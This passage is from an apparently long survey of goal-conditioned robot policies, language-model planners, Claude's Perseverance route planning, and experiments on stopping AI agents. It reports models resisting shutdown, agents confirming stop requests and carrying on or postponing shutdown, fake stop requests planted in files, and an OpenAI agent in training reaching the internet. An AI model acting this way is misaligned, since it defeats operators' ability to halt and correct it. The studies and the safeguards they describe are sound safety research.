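The method leaves the policy's weights unchanged, although its best version needs a second network trained without instructions. On the 50 new tasks, that version raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate from 13% to 22%, and the share of trials in which the robot did the original task fell from 61% to 36%. The method can only amplify the difference an instruction makes to the policy's movement, so it has no effect if the policy moves the same way with and without the instruction.

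Other repairs improved performance, but the researchers did not directly test whether they make a robot obey a changed goal. Lian and colleagues rewarded movements from which the instruction can be inferred, which raised success on four tasks in an unfamiliar simulator from 55% to 67%. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) found that a policy moved in the instructed direction in 98% of cases when the image matched the instruction, but in only 35% when the image came from a movement in the opposite direction. They then trained policies on words and movements without images before ordinary training, which raised success on real and simulated tasks.

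*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) uses a separate language network to make policies less sensitive to wording, which raised one policy's success with reworded instructions from 47% to 71%. Chen and colleagues recorded the same instruction being carried out in scenes that required different movements. A real robot trained on these recordings succeeded in 35 of 40 trials with objects in new positions, compared with 3 of 40 after ordinary training on the same number of recordings. Their method teaches a policy to use the scene properly, which it also needs to do to reach a goal.

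*π0.7* (2026) provides the strongest sign that broader training helps. It describes a policy trained on many robots, homes and tasks. In the training data, robots always put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a tub. When told to do the opposite, the policy did much better than $\pi_{0.5}$ and another predecessor. It also did better when told to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the researchers had collected data only for moving it from the fridge to the microwave. But all these instructions were possible to carry out. None of the experiments shows a single policy that follows changed goals, declines impossible ones and stays still when it has no goal.

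### Pursuing a stand-in for the goal

A policy can also skilfully pursue something that only accompanied its goal in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the best-known example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin after training, the agent often ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as well as before. The agent had no goal input, and its training reward fitted "get the coin" and "get to the end" equally well. Putting the coin elsewhere in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

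Chen and colleagues saw something similar in $\pi_{0.5}$ in 2026. In nine trials, they swapped the positions of two objects and then shifted the one now in the target's usual place. Each time, the robot adjusted its reach to the shift and went for that object instead of the one named in the instruction, pursuing a position that had always coincided with the goal.

A policy that takes a desired total reward as its goal can copy actions that reached that total only by luck. Suppose the training data contain people who took a job that pays 10 and people who bought a lottery ticket that costs 1 and pays 100 one time in 100. If a user asks the policy for a total of 99, it buys a ticket, because everyone in the data who got 99 had bought one, even though buying a ticket gains nothing on average. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes this problem and proposes grouping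 the training examples in a way that doesn't depend on luck, then labeling each one with its group's average reward. A planner with the correct probabilities would compare an average of 0 with a certain 10 and take the job.

### A four-part test

These experiments suggest a simple test for any system that takes its goal as an input. The tester chooses a scene in which several tasks are possible, then runs the system from the same starting state with the original goal, a changed goal, an impossible goal and an empty goal. For each run, the tester records whether the system moved and every task it completed, requested or not.

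| Goal | What should happen | What a classical planner does |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The robot does the task | Returns a plan for it |
| Changed, but possible | The robot does the new task | Returns a plan for the new goal, if its search finds one |
| Impossible | The robot stays still and reports the problem | Returns no plan, and can report that none exists if its search is complete and has enough time and memory |
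| Empty | The robot stays still | Returns a plan with no actions |

The planner does nothing when the goal is empty because the initial state already satisfies a goal with no facts in it. If the goal is meaningless text, the program that reads the problem file rejects it before planning begins. An MPC controller with an artificial target does less well on the impossible goal, because it goes to the nearest point it is allowed to hold. It also needs a target value, so its response to an empty goal depends on the surrounding software.

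For a trained policy, the changed goals should include some it never practised in that scene, and should vary the destination as well as the object. The impossible goals should go beyond absurd requests. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) lists instructions a robot should decline, including ones that name a missing object, fit several objects equally well or assume something false about the scene.

Because a robot can fail at an impossible task without refusing it, *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) pairs each impossible instruction with a possible version of the same task. The robot must succeed at the possible version and, when the task is impossible, stop acting as if it were attempting it. Measuring how strongly the network responds to the instruction is a poor substitute for observing what the robot does. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that empty instructions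 strongly affect $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7, yet both kept moving in Jang and colleagues' trials.

Testers also need to check what text reaches the network, because one widely used software package replaces an empty instruction for GR00T N1.7 with "Perform the task." They need many trials too, because a run without mistakes is weak evidence about rare failures, as it was for the spacecraft planners.

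A planner's good results depend on someone writing the goal correctly in the planner's language. If a speech recognizer or a language model translates a person's request into that goal, the test has to start from the original request. Otherwise it would miss cases where the translation turns an impossible request into a possible goal that nobody asked for, and the planner achieves that goal.

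## Tests of language models given their goals in text

A language model takes its goal as text, so a user can redirect it by typing a new request. The same model can plan deliveries, repair a program or draw a route for a Mars rover without retraining. As with the robot policies in the previous section, weights fixed during training determine how much the goal affects what the model does. But a language model can write out a complete plan, which people or programs can check before anyone acts on it.

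PDDL separates the goal, the starting state and the action descriptions and gives each a fixed meaning. A language model receives the user's request, the rules and the contents of any file it opens mixed together as text, and it has to judge which parts are instructions. Stating the goal in text makes it easy to change, but text from someone other than the user may change it too.

### Language models against classical planners

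*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models and classical planners on the same 360 tasks, 45 new ones in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. Some tasks involved stacking as many as 477 blocks, with plans of more than 1,000 steps, whereas the block-stacking tasks in PlanBench, a common test for language models, have at most five blocks. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, and could not use other software. The planners had 30 minutes per task.

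The models might have relied on familiar words such as "truck" and "drive". To test this, Corrêa and colleagues reran every task with all the names replaced by random strings, a change that makes no difference to a classical planner.

| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
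| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |

The best language model solved more tasks than the best planner when the tasks used ordinary names, and almost as many when the names were random. Developers have released stronger models since, so these scores probably understate what language models can do now.

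In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes recognized a domain from its structure despite the random names. It identified four domains this way, including Sokoban, so it may have drawn on similar tasks in its training data. It never identified the other four. But with random names it solved a net seven fewer tasks in each group of four domains, so recognition can't explain much of its success.

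The models and the planners were good at different tasks. Scorpion Maidu solved all 45 elevator tasks and 31 of the planetary rover tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36 and 16. In a sandwich-making domain, Gemini solved 44 and Scorpion Maidu 23. Someone who ran both and kept any valid plan would solve at least 279 of the 360 tasks, which is the sum of the better score in each domain. However, a language model takes far more computing power to run. The planners used one processor core and often finished within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Classical planners are also still well ahead when the task requires the shortest possible plan.

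A sound planner that runs out of time returns no plan, whereas a language model may return one that looks complete but has an unmet precondition partway through. Corrêa and colleagues therefore checked every plan with the validator VAL and discarded those that failed.

These tests count valid plans, so their scores don't measure how a model handles unsolvable tasks. A model that correctly answered "no plan exists" would score the same as one that invented a plan. The model's answer would also be less reliable than the same answer from a complete planner, which has ruled out every possibility. One remedy would be to ask the model for an inductive certificate of unsolvability, which a checker could test.

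### Pairing a model with a planner or a checker

In LLM+P (2023), a person writes the domain model, a language model translates a request in everyday language into a PDDL problem file, and a classical planner solves the problem. The language model then describes the plan in everyday language. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) surveys this approach and its extensions, in which the language model can also write the domain model.

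In LLM-Modulo, which Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, a language model suggests a plan and checking programs send back a list of errors. The model tries again until the checkers accept a plan or the system reaches its limit on attempts. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models could not plan on their own. That claim no longer holds for newer models, but the checkers are still useful because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and a user needs to know which ones.

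When a goal is impossible, a complete planner with enough time can report in LLM+P that the formal problem has no solution. In LLM-Modulo, the checkers reject each plan until the attempts run out, so the user can't tell whether the task is impossible or the model failed to solve it.

Both designs can still carry out the wrong request. In the example from the PDDL manual, someone wants to take a dictionary and a briefcase to the office and leave a paycheck at home. The table shows what happens when the language model makes various mistakes with this request and a validator then checks the plan.

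| The language model's mistake | Does the validator accept the plan? |
|---|---|
| The plan includes an action that isn't possible at that point | No |
| The plan leaves the dictionary at home | No |
| The goal omits "the paycheck is at home" | Yes |
| The goal names a different briefcase | Yes |
| The description of moving the briefcase omits that a paycheck inside it moves too | Yes |

The validator checks the plan only against the formal problem, so it cannot check whether that problem matches what the person meant. A language model that writes the domain model can introduce errors into it, and using a hand-written domain model that experts have reviewed removes that source of error.

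Writing the goal formally makes it easier for a person to check. GPT-5 found one valid plan with 1,729 steps, which few people would read, but the goal in the paycheck example has only three facts. If the screen showed only two of them, a user would have a fair chance of noticing that the paycheck was missing.

Repeated attempts also put more weight on the checker. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one bad plan in 1,000, and the language model keeps proposing bad plans that are independent of one another. The chance that the checker accepts one within 1,000 attempts is

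$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

Abdulaziz and Lammich showed that VAL can make such mistakes, so a formally verified validator is more useful in a system that retries many times than in one that checks a single plan.

### Claude's routes for the Perseverance rover

NASA used a language model, a simulation and human reviewers to plan two drives of the Perseverance rover, on 8 and 10 December 2025. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so the rover's drivers can't steer it directly. They mark a route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and the rover's navigation software helps it avoid obstacles in between. A bad route can end a mission. The earlier rover Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

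Engineers at JPL had Anthropic's model Claude choose the waypoints for these two drives. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that the engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then worked from orbital images and terrain slope data. According to JPL, it identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features and plotted a continuous path among them. It built the path from ten-metre segments, criticized its own work and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers originally developed for earlier Mars rovers.

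Before sending the commands to Mars, the engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They used the simulation to project the rover's positions and check for hazards along the way. They also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. One part of the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Pictures from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, so the drivers split the route more finely there than Claude had.

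Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres in two and a half hours on 10 December. JPL described the routes as made without input from human route planners. That description fits Claude's draft, but Anthropic reports that human drivers edited the route before the rover followed it.

The change in the corridor shows why the human review mattered. A simulation can test a route only against the terrain it contains, and the drivers had better pictures than Claude. Two successful drives are weak evidence of reliability, since both would succeed 64% of the time even if one such drive in five went wrong. Neither JPL nor Anthropic compares Claude's routes with routes that people drew independently over the same ground. The engineers estimate that Claude will halve their route-planning time.

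### Telling a model to stop

Nobody needed to interrupt Claude while it drew those routes, because the rover could not move until people approved them. But an agent that edits files or runs commands as it works has to respond when someone tells it to stop.

Thorstad describes the most comprehensive experiment he found on shutdown resistance, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting shutdown if it went on to answer later problems. When not instructed to accept shutdown, three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

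An instruction to comply with shutdown greatly reduced resistance in two of the three models. GPT-5 resisted in 0% of trials and o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction made clear that shutdown came before the current task. It fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance to shutdown may arise in some leading models and be hard to remove. Thorstad finds the high initial rates unsurprising, since the experimenters had told the models to finish a task and had given them no reason to think shutdown would do anything but interrupt it. He adds that the experiment covered only one kind of task, with nothing harmful at stake, and that the resistance that remained under clear instructions came mostly from one model. He also cites a follow-up by researchers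 at Google DeepMind, in which resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to shut down, and also when they explained that a more capable system would replace the model.

These objections count against the idea that the models valued their own survival, but they matter less for correctability. An operator whose stop request fails 72% of the time has a serious problem whether the model is confused or trying to finish the task. Clearer wording solved the problem in these experiments, but operators in an emergency may not have tested their wording in advance.

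*ShutdownMod* (October 2026) covers newer models and a wider range of tasks. It inserted stop requests into recordings of agents working on programming and command-line tasks and into recorded conversations between developers and a coding assistant. It tested seven models with six wordings of the request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The agents could use a program to check a request's signature and find out whether it came from their trusted operator.

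With this check available, agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on the programming tasks, 1.4% on the developer conversations and 3.6% on the command-line tasks. The two sets of benchmark tasks were also run without the check, and fake stop requests were planted in files and query results that the agents read. In the planted tests, stopping was a mistake. The table gives results for the command-line tasks.

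| Model | Ignored a real request, with signature check | Ignored a real request, without check | Stopped for a planted request, without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
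| Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, an agent has to guess who wrote each request. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed real requests but also obeyed most of the fake ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fakes but also almost a quarter of the real requests. With the check, Fable 5 obeyed every real request in this set, so most of its earlier refusals probably came from doubt about the sender. The comparison isn't exact, because agents with the check were also told who their operator was and reminded that they could verify the request.

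The wording of the request also affected how often agents ignored it. On the command-line tasks without the check, agents ignored 31.1% of requests that mentioned a nearly exhausted budget for text, but only 3.1% of those that mentioned a human overseer. Kimi took one budget warning as a reason to finish quickly. With the check, Qwen ignored 18.2% of plain requests to stop in the developer conversations, although its average in that setting was only 6.1%.

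In 60.8% of the failures in the developer conversations, the agent confirmed that a request was real and carried on regardless. In 18.5% of the annotated failures in that setting, the agent agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing a shutdown, perhaps by mistake. In most failures on the benchmark tasks, the agent issued its next command without comment, so an operator who watched only for explicit refusals would miss them.

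The tests have two limitations. The software blocked any commands that the agents issued, so "stopping" means that an agent gave the right answer, not that a running process ended. The agents may also have recognized that they were being tested. Two other language models estimated the probability that each recording or conversation was an evaluation. Their estimates averaged 0.948 and 0.975 for the two sets of benchmark recordings once these contained the stop request. The average was 0.79 for the developer conversations, close to the 0.81 for real conversations.

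Even a low failure rate matters when an operator runs many agents. If 0.3% of agents ignore a request to stop, an operator who sends it to 1,000 agents can expect about three to keep working.

### Stopping a model from outside

An operator can avoid relying on the model's answer by cutting off its output, much as ground controllers could shut down the Remote Agent. OpenAI has built such a safeguard for its own research. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model produces output, including training and evaluation, and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

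Two months earlier, on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached the public internet. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got through, and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the employee had decided to halt the run on acknowledging the alert, a system that could do so in 35 seconds would have ended it within 16 minutes of the first contact.

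Most of those 16 minutes would have passed before anyone decided to act, so a faster halt could save little more. Earlier detection and a reliable automatic stop would both help. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, training now runs without an internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

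Like the shutdown systems in process plants, Control Room works whatever the model's goal is. It also stops the models' output if it fails itself, so a breakdown can't leave them running without a working halt system. But a plant's shutdown system can usually act on a simple measurement, such as pressure. Misbehaviour by a language model is harder to measure, so the halt system depends on monitoring software and staff to recognize it, and nobody orders a stop if they miss it.

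Cutting off output can also be unsafe. An agent steering a car towards an obstacle can cause a crash by doing nothing. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore designed a guardrail, ReGuard, that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. It extends the safety filters of control engineering to agents that work with text. A function $\ell(s)$ measures how far state $s$ is from failure, with negative values for failure itself. The guardrail then estimates

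$$V = \max_{\pi}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; \ell(s_t),$$

which is the closest the agent will come to failure if it does everything it can to avoid failing. If $V$ would be negative after a proposed action, failure has become unavoidable, so the guardrail substitutes its own action.

For example, suppose a shopping agent has $70 of goods in its cart and a budget of $50, and it can remove two more items before checkout. Removing the two most expensive items, at $12 and $10, would bring the total to $48, within the budget. If the agent proposes to remove a $3 item first, the lowest total it can reach is $55. A filter that looks only one step ahead would approve this removal because it lowers the total, while a filter that looks ahead to checkout would reject it and remove the $12 item.

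Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model to make these estimates and choose the replacement actions. When it drove a simulated car by itself, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of trials and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5%. A version of the guardrail that had the car's exact position instead of a description in words succeeded in 85.2%. In the shopping test, the guardrail and the older GPT-4o both stayed within budget for seven of eight carts.

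The same guardrail protected three different models without access to their weights, much as a predictive safety filter can protect any controller. In another test, it gave spoken-style advice to a language model playing a human driver, and the driver's failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. The failure rate fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%, for a driver who followed only urgent-sounding advice.

These results are much weaker than the proofs for robust MPC, because the guardrail's estimates come from training. It overestimated its own ability to recover, and it flagged only 56% of the actions from which it then failed to recover. A tube controller prevents every violation as long as the disturbances stay within the stated bounds, but no such bound exists for this network's errors.

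The guardrail also needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions lead to harm, and no such simulator exists for many of the jobs people give language models. ReGuard's safety rule is fixed during training, so a user who wanted it to enforce a different kind of rule would have to train it again. The operators of Google's cooling system could enter a new limit while the plant was running.
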